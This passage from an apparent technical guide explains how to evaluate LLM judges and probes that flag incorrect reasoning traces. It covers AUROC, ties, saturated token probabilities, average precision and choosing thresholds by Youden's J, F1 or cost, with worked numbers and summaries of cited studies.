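Qi and colleagues report verdict AUROCs throughout, and by "errors" they mean the judge's own wrong verdicts, of either kind. On one of their checks, sending 17.6% of verdicts to a person caught 71.1% of these errors. Gulati and Wunder measure the AUROC that matters for error detection. Their p(YES) had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.87 across three models and two mathematics benchmarks.

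Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) also use the verdict AUROC in *VERA*, because they define reliability as the probability that a verdict agrees with a verified reference. They compared three signals on human preferences between chatbot answers. For Qwen3-14B without task-specific training, the verdict AUROC was 0.595 for stated confidence, 0.710 for token probability and 0.744 for VERA, which reads the model's internal activations. After training on judging tasks, token probability did about as well as VERA, and stated confidence fell to about 0.53.

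On a private auditing task, the same untrained judge gave nearly every case the same verdict, yet VERA had a verdict AUROC of 0.831. This is possible because if a judge calls every trace correct, its verdict is right exactly when the trace is correct, so the verdict AUROC equals the AUROC for finding incorrect traces.

### Ties and saturated scores

The invented judge uses six scores, so an evaluator has six useful thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.20 raises the false-alarm rate from 0.025 to 0.10, and no threshold gives a rate in between. An evaluator who could accept a rate of at most 0.05 would have to use 0.40, which gives a recall of 0.45. AUROC counts each tie between an incorrect trace and a correct trace as one half, and 606 of the 6,400 pairs are tied.

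Kwok and colleagues measured how many ties come from discarding probabilities. When the judge gave a single rating to each agent run, 26.7% of comparisons were ties. Averaging 16 ratings reduced this to 5.5%, and the expected rating produced no ties even with one evaluation. They also repeated one difficult comparison 100 times. Both agent runs had sped up a database query, but only one had properly checked that the new query gave the same results.

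| Score | Right run higher | Tie | Wrong run higher | Right, ties counting one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56% |
| Expected rating, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69% |
| Expected rating, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% |

The expected rating was the better score because it correctly ordered most of the pairs that the single rating tied. It did put the wrong run ahead 31 times, which the single rating never did.

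Token probabilities have a different problem, saturation, which means that nearly every value is close to 0 or 1. Qi and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1-mini gave its verdict in a structured JSON format, 99.4% to 100% of the answer probabilities were above 0.999. (The paper calls these values log-probabilities, but a log-probability cannot be above zero.) They also found that three Qwen3.5 models often had higher answer-token confidence on wrong verdicts than on right ones. The table gives verdict AUROCs for FEVER and for SummEval, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with a news article.

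| Judge | SummEval: token | SummEval: VERDI | FEVER: token | FEVER: VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 | 0.717 | 0.523 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.373 | 0.681 | 0.494 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.417 | 0.654 | 0.421 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.325 | 0.637 | 0.479 | 0.560 |

The Qwen token scores have verdict AUROCs from 0.32 to 0.49, all below chance. Saturation can't fully explain results like these, because the paper describes saturated confidence as a constant, and a constant would have a verdict AUROC of exactly 0.5. GPT-4.1-mini's 0.371 on SummEval means that the tiny differences in confidence above 0.999 still tended to rank wrong verdicts above correct ones.

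The comparison also favours VERDI somewhat, because its regression learned from labelled data whether each feature should raise or lower confidence, while the token score had no such adjustment. Reversing the token score of Qwen3.5-27B on SummEval would give 0.675, higher than VERDI's 0.637. VERDI would still lead in the other seven comparisons.

Token confidence can work well. On the company's internal check for whether a text makes any claims about an applicant, GPT-4.1-mini's token probability had a verdict AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.806 for VERDI. An evaluator can avoid creating extra ties by saving log-probabilities at full precision, because probabilities of 0.9991 and 0.99999 both become 1.00 when rounded to two decimals.

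### Reasoning before the verdict

Letting a judge reason before its verdict usually makes the verdict more accurate, but it can make the score worse. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested this on safety detection, where the model decides whether a request or a reply is unsafe, and hallucination detection, where it decides whether an answer goes beyond the documents supplied with the question. They used ordinary language models, models built to reason, and models fine-tuned for each task.

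Each model classified the same examples with and without reasoning. The researchers added the opening of a JSON answer, either directly after the prompt or after the model had finished reasoning, and read the probability the model gave each of the two labels as the next token. They then set the threshold so that at most 1% of the negative examples (safe texts or faithful answers) were wrongly flagged, and measured recall.

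| Classifier | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, no reasoning | Recall at 1%, reasoning | Recall at 1%, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned for safety | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Lynx-8B, fine-tuned for hallucination | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Lynx-70B, fine-tuned for hallucination | 86.5% | 76.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning model, hallucination | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

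Reasoning improved accuracy for all four classifiers but reduced their recall when the false-alarm rate was limited to 1%. The safety classifier lost almost two thirds of its recall at that limit. At its default threshold with reasoning, it had a recall of 76.9% but a false-alarm rate of 15.3%. The differences between results with and without reasoning were smaller when the limit was 3% or 5%.

The distribution of the scores explains this. With reasoning, most of the safety classifier's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for examples it got wrong. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and its wrong scores were less extreme. To see how the extreme scores arise, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and read the probabilities. One harmless request, for a short video script about making money with AI tools, started with a 9% probability of being unsafe.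 After the model wrote that such a video might attract people vulnerable to scams, the probability rose to 99%.

On average, the probability of the positive class rose steadily in the false alarms they examined. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose cases that had ended in a false alarm, which had to finish with a high probability. The heavier tails in the scores of all examples are better evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* offers the simple explanation that the judge reaches its decision during its reasoning and the verdict token only copies it. In that case, the token's probability is a poor measure of how close the decision was.

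When the limit on false alarms is strict, a few confident mistakes can sharply reduce recall. In the invented set, a 1% limit allows one false alarm among the 160 correct traces. A threshold of 0.70 stays within that limit and catches 8 of the 40 incorrect traces. If one more correct trace had a score of 0.70, the false-alarm rate at that threshold would be 1.25%. No trace scores above 0.70, so a higher threshold would flag nothing, and recall at the 1% limit would fall from 0.20 to 0.

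Chegini and colleagues also compared token scores with stated confidence, using QwQ-32B on nine safety datasets.

| Score | Recall at 1%, reasoning | Recall at 1%, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| Stated confidence | 15.5% | 10.0% |

Stated confidence had zero recall on five of the nine datasets without reasoning and on four with it. Stated confidence and token scores ranked examples similarly overall, with a rank correlation above 0.8. The researchers think stated confidence fails at the 1% limit because it takes too few values to set the threshold finely. Reasoning improved stated confidence enough, though, that token scores were only slightly better on average.

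Averaging the token scores from both modes worked well, though it requires two passes per example. For QwQ-32B on hallucination detection, it raised recall at the 1% limit to 58.0%, above either mode alone, and kept accuracy at 86.0%. When the model reasoned, telling it to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also helped, raising recall on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%.

None of these tasks involves judging a reasoning trace, so the result may not carry over. Finding a mistake in a long calculation probably depends more on working through it than spotting an unsafe request does. The hallucination data already include one exception, the questions about COVID-19 research, where QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, its false alarm rate on these questions was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so the strict limit lowered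 recall only slightly.

Laddha and colleagues compare quick and reasoned verdicts on reasoning traces, but their design can't show which gives better recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. The judge sees a reference answer and returns a verdict without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust for a 1% false-alarm rate. The prompt for quick verdicts also tells the judge to look only at the final answer, so the two conditions differ in task as well as in amount of reasoning. Some models can't give a quick verdict because they spend the whole ten-token allowance on reasoning. For a judge that can work both ways, an evaluator should score the tuning traces with and without reasoning and compare recall at the false-alarm rate the application can tolerate.

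## AUROC: how well the score ranks the traces

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, covers every threshold, unlike recall at a single false-alarm rate, so an evaluator can use it to compare scores before choosing a threshold. It is 1 if every incorrect trace has a higher error score than every correct trace, and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

### Counting the pairs

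The invented set has 40 × 160 = 6,400 pairs of one incorrect and one correct trace. A pair counts as 1 if the incorrect trace has the higher error score, 0.5 if the scores tie, and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the sum of these values divided by 6,400.

An incorrect trace with a score of 0.20 ranks above 144 correct traces, ties with 12 and ranks below 4, so it gets 144 + 12/2 = 150 points. Ten incorrect traces have this score, so together they get 1,500 points.

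| Error score | Incorrect traces | Correct traces scored lower | Correct traces tied | Points per incorrect trace | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8 | 159 | 1 | 159.5 | 1,276 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 156 | 3 | 157.5 | 1,575 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 144 | 12 | 150 | 1,500 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 120 | 24 | 132 | 924 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 80 | 40 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | | | | 5,655 |

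AUROC is 5,655 / 6,400, or 0.884. The judge orders 5,352 pairs correctly, ties 606 and gets 442 wrong. Counting ties as losses would give 0.836, and counting them as wins would give 0.931, so the tie rule is worth checking when a judge uses few distinct scores. Most software sorts the traces and uses the sum of the incorrect ones' ranks to get the same total, called the Mann–Whitney U, without going through the pairs.

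### The ROC curve

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 |

The curve starts at the bottom left, where the judge flags nothing. It climbs almost vertically to a recall of 0.45, bends to the right, and is nearly flat by the end. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.02 flags the last 80 correct traces but only 2 more incorrect ones. Random scores would give a straight line from the bottom left corner to the top right. Straight lines join the points on the curve because an evaluator could reach any position between two points by flagging a random part of a group of tied traces.

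The area under the curve equals the share of points won, as the strip between false-alarm rates of 0.025 and 0.10 shows. The strip's width comes from the 12 correct traces scored 0.20. The curve's height is 18/40 at the left edge, because 18 incorrect traces scored higher than 0.20, and 28/40 at the right edge, because another 10 scored exactly 0.20. The rectangle below the height of 18/40 represents the 12 × 18 = 216 pairs that the judge orders correctly. The triangle above it represents the 12 × 10 = 120 ties, which count one half each because a triangle has half the area of its rectangle. The strip contributes 216 + 60 = 276 of the 6,400 points, an area of 0.043. All six strips add up to 0.884.

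### What AUROC ignores

Because AUROC depends only on the order of the traces, it stays at 0.884 if an evaluator halves every error score in the invented set. But a threshold of 0.20 then flags only the traces that used to score 0.40 or more, and recall falls from 0.70 to 0.45. AUROC therefore doesn't measure how well a judge's verdicts detect errors at a particular threshold.

AUROC doesn't measure calibration either. If the original scores are probabilities of error, they add up to about 23 expected errors, but the set contains 40. Halving the scores widens this gap without changing AUROC. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) calls this property "isotonic invariance" and argues that it makes AUROC insufficient for assessing how reliable a model's confidence in its own answers is. The objection matters if someone reads the score as a probability.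 Gulati and Wunder report no calibration measure, because sending the worst-scoring 5% of answers to a reviewer uses only the order of the scores.

Rescaling can change AUROC if it merges different scores. Reducing scores to yes-or-no verdicts creates many ties, and in one study this lowered the judges' AUROC by up to 0.29.

AUROC also stays the same when prevalence changes, as long as the score distribution within each class stays the same. With ten times as many correct traces, spread over the six scores in the same proportions, the judge would win 56,550 of 64,000 pairs, so AUROC would still be 0.884. But at threshold 0.20 it would raise 160 false alarms instead of 16, and precision would fall from 0.64 to 0.15, so most of its flags would be wrong despite the good AUROC.

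### Why a harder mix of problems changes it

Prevalence rarely changes by itself. Harder problems produce more incorrect traces, but they also change what the correct and incorrect traces look like, which affects how the judge scores them.

Suppose the 82 traces scored 0.02 all came from easy problems, and the evaluator removes those problems. This leaves 38 incorrect and 80 correct traces, and the judge gets 2,535 points from 3,040 pairs. AUROC drops from 0.884 to 0.834, even though the remaining traces' scores are unchanged, because the easy problems had supplied 80 correct traces that were simple to rank below the rest.

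Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for this effect. It separates the pairs in which both traces attempt the same problem from the pairs in which they attempt different ones:

AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. A score that depends only on the problem gives every attempt at a problem the same value, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. Its AUROC between problems can still be high, because traces for hard problems are more likely to be wrong.

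*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are correct, and all ten get a certainty score of 1. One response to the second is correct, and all ten score 0. The score can't separate correct from incorrect responses to either question, yet its AUROC over all twenty responses is 0.9. Bulut's formula shows why. Of the 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, 18 are within a question, and these all tie, so each counts as half. Of the other 82, 81 are in the right order. The AUROC is therefore 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

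Real scores show a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues measured five models' certainty about each token in their answers to mathematics and science questions. The AUROC of one certainty score, averaged over models and benchmarks, was 0.799 over all pairs and 0.801 over pairs from different questions, but only 0.583 over pairs from the same question. The first two figures are nearly equal because few pairs share a question.

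A predictor can get a high AUROC without reading the trace. Bulut took 192,315 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written to 91,573 problems and scored each solution by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem were correct. The AUROC was 0.873, even though most problems had only one other attempt. Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe that uses a model's internal activations after the first four tokens of its reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 over all problems, but 0.496, indistinguishable from chance, within the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect attempts to compare.

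These were certainty scores and probes, and a judge that reads the whole trace has more information to use. But judges can also rank traces poorly within a problem. In *ReasonOps*, models that checked their own traces had a within-problem AUROC of only 0.512, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. The low score is partly due to those models, because a classifier trained on the kinds of reasoning step in each trace reached 0.701 on the same measure.

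Whether this matters depends on how the judge is used. The ability to recognise hard problems helps a deployer decide which questions to send to a reviewer. It doesn't help someone choose the best of several attempts at one problem. That person should calculate AUROC separately for each problem that has both correct and incorrect traces, then average the results. When the test set has one trace per problem, λ is 0 and AUROC can't be calculated within problems. The evaluator can still ask the judge to predict failure from the question alone, then check how much AUROC improves when the judge also reads the trace.

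### AUROC as an average over review budgets

A deployer who can check only 5% of answers needs a judge that ranks errors at the very top. Gulati and Wunder derive an identity showing that AUROC measures little of this ability.

Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate. The review budget m is the fraction of all traces that the judge flags, which combines flagged incorrect traces and flagged correct ones:

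m = πR + (1 − π)F

A small increase in the budget is therefore dm = π dR + (1 − π) dF. Averaging recall over all budgets from 0 to 1 gives

∫R dm = π∫R dR + (1 − π)∫R dF

In the first integral on the right, R runs from 0 to 1, so the integral is 1/2. The second is the area under the ROC curve. Hence

average recall over all budgets = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

In the invented set this is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.884 = 0.807. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 0.90. (An average over the 200 whole-number budgets, from 1 trace to 200, is higher by 1/(2 × 200), or 0.0025.)

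The average gives every budget the same weight, so a judge can raise its AUROC by doing better at an 80% budget, even though hardly anyone would review 80% of a model's answers. Reviewing 5% of the invented set means checking 10 traces, the 9 that scored 0.70 and one picked at random from the 13 that scored 0.40. Expected recall is 0.22, and no judge could exceed 0.25, because 10 checks can find at most 10 of the 40 errors. At 80%, recall is 0.98.

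### A judge's score against a probe on its activations

Gulati and Wunder tested whether this difference matters in practice. They used three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on GSM8K and on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Each model answered every problem once and then judged its own answer. The first score was the judge's token probability, p(YES). The second came from a probe that read the model's activations just before it gave its verdict. To build the probe, they picked the 32 attention heads (components of the model that move information between tokens) that best separated correct from wrong answers in the training data. They trained five small networks on the outputs of those heads and averaged the networks' predictions.

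Both scores ranked the same test answers and flagged the same number of them. The last column of the table gives the recall of a perfect ranking when 5% of the answers are reviewed, which is the number of answers reviewed divided by the number of errors.

| Model and benchmark | Prevalence | AUROC: judge | AUROC: probe | Recall at 5%: judge | Recall at 5%: probe | Recall at 5%: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
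| Gemma, GSM8K | 0.061 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.263 | 0.487 | 0.825 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.081 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.308 | 0.402 | 0.617 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.178 | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.120 | 0.227 | 0.279 |
| Gemma, MATH | 0.184 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.200 | 0.254 | 0.272 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.270 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.157 | 0.170 | 0.185 |
| Llama, MATH | 0.494 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.080 | 0.101 | 0.101 |

Qwen on GSM8K is the clearest case. The judge's AUROC is 0.015 higher than the probe's, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, so AUROC does not show which score is better. When 5% of the answers are reviewed, the probe finds 43 of the 107 errors and the judge finds 33, a difference of 9.3 percentage points in recall. The error rate among the unreviewed answers is 5.1% with the probe and 5.9% with the judge. Averaged over all budgets, the judge has slightly higher recall, 0.843 against 0.830, so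 it must overtake the probe at larger budgets. By 20% review, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

For Llama on MATH, the AUROC gap of 0.169 is the largest of the six, but recall at 5% differs by only 0.021. Almost half of Llama's answers are wrong, so 223 reviews can find at most a tenth of the errors. The probe reaches that maximum, so practically every answer it selected was wrong, while about a fifth of the answers the judge selected were correct. Recall at a fixed budget is hard to interpret without its maximum, particularly when comparing data with different error rates.

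The probe also had the advantage of training on roughly 7,000 labelled answers per model and benchmark, while p(YES) used no labels. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a fairer test would train a classifier on p(YES) and other features of the output. Because the data contain one answer per problem, all of these AUROCs are between problems in Bulut's sense. When the researchers split MATH by its five difficulty levels, the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.94 in every group, although prevalence ranged from 3.7% to 74.8%. The probe's score therefore reflects more than the benchmark's difficulty level, though problems within a level can still differ in difficulty.

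The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers trained the probe on one benchmark and tested it on the other.

| Model and test benchmark | Judge | Probe trained on same benchmark | Probe trained on other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
| Gemma, MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
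| Llama, GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Llama, MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

AUROC fell in all six cases, by 0.040 to 0.270, and the transferred probe beat the judge only for Llama on GSM8K. The benchmark may not be the whole cause, because the MATH runs also used lower-precision model weights and allowed replies twice as long. The effects of these differences can't be separated in this study.

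A much cruder detector, which used seven surface features such as the number of words and digits in the solution, transferred better. Its AUROC fell by at most 0.030. For Llama on MATH, its AUROC after transfer was 0.771, compared with 0.696 for the model's own judgement. Long solutions probably go with hard problems, so this score too may mostly measure difficulty. Either way, a judge with a lower AUROC than a word count adds little, and a word count is an easy baseline to report.

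### Average precision and partial AUROC

Average precision puts more weight on the top of the ranking. It takes the precision at each threshold and weights it by the recall gained there:

average precision = Σ (recall at this threshold − recall at the previous one) × precision at this threshold

| Threshold | Precision | Recall gained | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8/9 = 0.889 | 0.20 | 0.178 |
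| 0.40 | 18/22 = 0.818 | 0.25 | 0.205 |
| 0.20 | 28/44 = 0.636 | 0.25 | 0.159 |
| 0.10 | 35/75 = 0.467 | 0.175 | 0.082 |
| 0.05 | 38/118 = 0.322 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| 0.02 | 40/200 = 0.200 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.657 |

A score that gave every trace the same value would have an average precision of 0.20, the prevalence. Average precision is one way to estimate the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR or AUPRC). Some code instead joins the points of that curve with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1. That gives 0.723 here, which is too high because precision between two thresholds falls below the straight line.

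Two small changes to the invented set show how AUROC and average precision differ in weighting. If the one correct trace that scored 0.70 had scored 0.40 instead, AUROC would rise by 0.001 and average precision by 0.022. If a correct trace that scored 0.10 had scored 0.05 instead, both would rise by about 0.001. For Qwen on GSM8K, average precision also showed a gap between the probe (0.538) and the judge (0.419) that AUROC did not show.

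Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on prevalence. With ten times as many correct traces in the invented set, it would fall from 0.657 to 0.222. Zhao and colleagues' tests of a circuit-based detector on single reasoning steps show how much this affects comparisons between datasets.

| Dataset | Incorrect steps | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
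| Boolean problems | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.0097 | About 5 |
| Arithmetic problems | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.289 | About 24 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.143 | About 2 |

The detector has a higher AUROC on the Boolean problems than on GSM8K. Its precision-recall area, however, is nearly fifteen times higher on GSM8K, mainly because errors are about thirty times as common there. The detector ranks Boolean steps fairly well, but a person checking the steps it flags would find very few errors.

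*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the precision-recall area is not generally better than AUROC for comparing models when the positive class is rare, although many researchers recommend it in that case. The paper also shows that the precision-recall area can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. For a judge of reasoning, those groups are the hard problems, so choosing a judge by average precision could favour one that improves on hard problems over one that improves on easy ones. That may suit a deployer whose users mostly ask hard questions, but the deployer should choose it deliberately.

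Partial AUROC measures the area under only the part of the ROC curve that an evaluator would use. If the evaluator could never accept a false-alarm rate above 0.10, that is the area to the left of that point, which is 0.0498 in the invented set. Dividing by the width of 0.10 gives 0.498, the average recall over the acceptable range. Random scores would give an average recall of 0.05. Some software instead rescales the area so that chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1, which makes the same result 0.736, so a report needs to state both the limit and the convention. Tightening the limit to 0.025 lowers the average recall to 0.27.

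## Choosing the threshold

AUROC and average precision summarise the judge's whole ranking, but a deployed judge needs one threshold. Statistical software often reports an "optimal" threshold, but "optimal" is meaningless until the evaluator names a criterion, because different criteria give different thresholds from the same scores. The invented judge has six operating points.

| Threshold | Traces flagged | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 | J |
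|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.889 | 0.327 | 0.194 |
| 0.40 | 22 | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.425 |
| 0.20 | 44 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.636 | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| 0.10 | 75 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.467 | 0.609 | 0.625 |
| 0.05 | 118 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.322 | 0.481 | 0.450 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0 |

Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate, peaks at a threshold of 0.10, while F1 peaks at 0.20 and accuracy at 0.40. If a missed error is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.05.

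One calculation gives the rules for J, F1 and cost. Lowering the threshold past one more score makes the judge also flag the *a* incorrect and *b* correct traces with that score. This improves the criterion only if the group's error rate, a / (a + b), is above the criterion's break-even value. The break-even value applies to the observed error rate, not to the score. For example, the group that scored 0.20 in the invented set has an error rate of 10/22, or 0.45.

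### Maximum J

*Index for rating diagnostic tests* (Youden, 1950) introduced a single number, J, for how well a medical test separates diseased from healthy people. On the ROC curve, J is the height of an operating point above the diagonal that random scores would give.

With P incorrect and N correct traces in the whole set, flagging one more group changes J by

a/P − b/N

The change in J, a/P − b/N, is positive when a/b is greater than P/N, or equivalently when a / (a + b) is greater than P / (P + N). The break-even rate is therefore the prevalence. Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 changes J by 7/40 − 24/160 = +0.025, and lowering it further to 0.05 changes J by 3/40 − 40/160 = −0.175.

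*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that J weights a miss and a false alarm equally only at a prevalence of 0.5, although Youden described the two mistakes as equally undesirable under J. J gives equal weight to the two rates, but in the invented set one miss lowers recall by 1/40 and one false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by 1/160. Maximising J therefore gives a miss four times the weight of a false alarm. In general, this ratio is (1 − prevalence) / prevalence.

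Smits illustrates the consequence with two hypothetical groups of 120 people, with prevalences of 25% and 75%. The test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, so maximizing J gives the same threshold. In the first group, that threshold makes one missed case count as much as three false alarms, while in the second, one false alarm counts as much as three missed cases. Smits doubts that a doctor's preferences would change like this between populations. Similarly, someone deploying an LLM judge has no obvious reason to care more about each wrong answer just because wrong answers have become rarer.

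Maximizing J is appropriate when both classes deserve equal weight regardless of their sizes. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges used to compare how often different models misbehave. Smits also accepts it for screening in a population with low prevalence, where a positive result leads only to a visit to a doctor. Flagging a trace for a second look by a reviewer is similar, provided reviews take little effort. Smits, too, recommends the area under the ROC curve for comparing prompts before a threshold is needed.

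### Maximum F1

F1 equals 2TP / (flagged + P), where "flagged" is the number of traces the judge flags. Adding a group adds 2a to the numerator and a + b to the denominator. A fraction rises when the ratio of the two additions is greater than the fraction itself, so F1 rises when

2a / (a + b) > F1, or a / (a + b) > F1 / 2

At the threshold that maximizes F1, the judge flags exactly the groups whose error rate exceeds half the best F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove this for calibrated probabilities and give a more general version for other scores. The best F1 in the invented set is 0.667, so the break-even error rate is 0.333. The judge therefore flags the group scored 0.20, whose error rate is 0.455, but not the group scored 0.10, whose error rate is 0.226.

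Applying the calibrated version to an uncalibrated judge gives the wrong threshold. The invented judge's scores are too low, so an evaluator who flagged every score above 0.333 would flag only traces scoring 0.40 or higher and get an F1 of 0.581. The remedy is to calculate F1 at each threshold on labelled traces. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that if a score ranks cases in the same order as their true probabilities, some threshold on that score achieves the best possible F1.

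A break-even rate of F1/2 implies that a miss is 2/F1 − 1 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio is 2 in the invented set. The ratio is never below 1, because F1 cannot exceed 1, and it rises as the judge gets worse. For a judge whose best F1 is 0.40, the rule weights a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, even though the application has not changed.

In the extreme case, a judge gives every trace the same score. Lipton and colleagues prove that the best policy for expected F1 is then to flag everything, however rare the positives are. They warn about this effect in a system that tags medical articles with 26,853 possible labels. If the system loses the information it needs to recognise a rare label, tuning that label's threshold for F1 makes it apply the label very often.

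The verdict on a trace can also depend on the other traces in its batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the F1 rule flags an item with a 0.1 probability of being positive if that is the highest probability in the batch. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the break-even rate is about 1/3, so the rule does not flag the same item.

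Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 is reasonable for a benchmark that ranks judges by F1, since a judge with an untuned threshold would score lower because of a setting that is easy to change. This choice is harder to defend for deployment, because the weight it gives a missed error relative to a false alarm depends on how good the judge is.

### Minimum expected cost

A deployer who can compare the harm of the two mistakes can use that comparison directly. If a trace has probability p of being incorrect, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c(false alarm), and passing it has an expected cost of p × c(miss). Flagging is cheaper when

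p > c(false alarm) / (c(false alarm) + c(miss))

If a miss is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even error rate is 1/20, or 0.05. The group scored 0.05 has an error rate of 3/43, or 0.070, so the judge should flag it. The group scored 0.02 has a rate of 2/82, or 0.024, so it should pass. If each false alarm counts as one unit, the 2 misses and 80 false alarms at threshold 0.05 give a total loss of 2 × 19 + 80 = 118, compared with 135 at 0.10 and 244 at 0.20.

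The group error rates confirm all three choices.

| Score group | Error rate | Above 0.20 (J) | Above 0.333 (F1) | Above 0.05 (cost, 19 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8/9 = 0.889 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.40 | 10/13 = 0.769 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.20 | 10/22 = 0.455 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.10 | 7/31 = 0.226 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.05 | 3/43 = 0.070 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.02 | 2/82 = 0.024 | No | No | No |

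The simple formula sets the cost of a correct verdict to zero, which is wrong if a person reviews every flagged trace, because correct flags also take time to review. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, finds a similar mistake in a well-known dataset of loan applicants. The dataset's cost table assigns 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. Elkan points out that the two entries should be equal, because either refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash flow.

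Reviewing a trace takes about the same time whether or not the trace is incorrect. Suppose a review costs 1 and an error that reaches a user costs 20. If p is the probability that a trace is incorrect, flagging it costs 1 and passing it costs 20p on average, so the break-even rate is 1/20. In the simple formula, the cost of a miss is 19, not 20, because catching the error would still have required a review. This correction is tiny here, but it matters when an error costs little more than a review. If an error costs 2, the right break-even rate is 1/2, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.40. Entering 2 as the cost of a miss would give a rate of 1/3 and a threshold of 0.20.

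If reviewers miss 40% of the errors they are shown, reviewing an incorrect trace saves only 12 of the 20 units on average. The break-even rate rises to 1/12, or 0.083, and the best threshold moves from 0.05 to 0.10.

Few deployers can state their cost ratio exactly, but a rough estimate is usually enough because each threshold is best over a range of ratios. Flagging a group of traces reduces total cost when the cost ratio exceeds the number of correct traces in the group divided by the number of incorrect ones.

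| Threshold | Cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|
| Flag nothing | Below 0.125 |
| 0.70 | 0.125 to 0.3 |
| 0.40 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| 0.20 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| 0.10 | 3.4 to 13.3 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 to 40 |
| 0.02 (flag everything) | Above 40 |

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so its ratio is 1. The ratio is 2 for F1 and 4 for J. A deployer who thinks a miss is between five and ten times as bad as a false alarm can choose a threshold of 0.10 without settling the exact ratio.

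The formula needs true probabilities, while the search over thresholds needs only labelled traces. Elkan recommends the search for classifiers that rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, a fault that many LLM judges share. Sheng and Ling compared the two approaches in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, using decision trees on 12 datasets. The threshold found by search had the lower total cost on nine datasets and the same cost on one.

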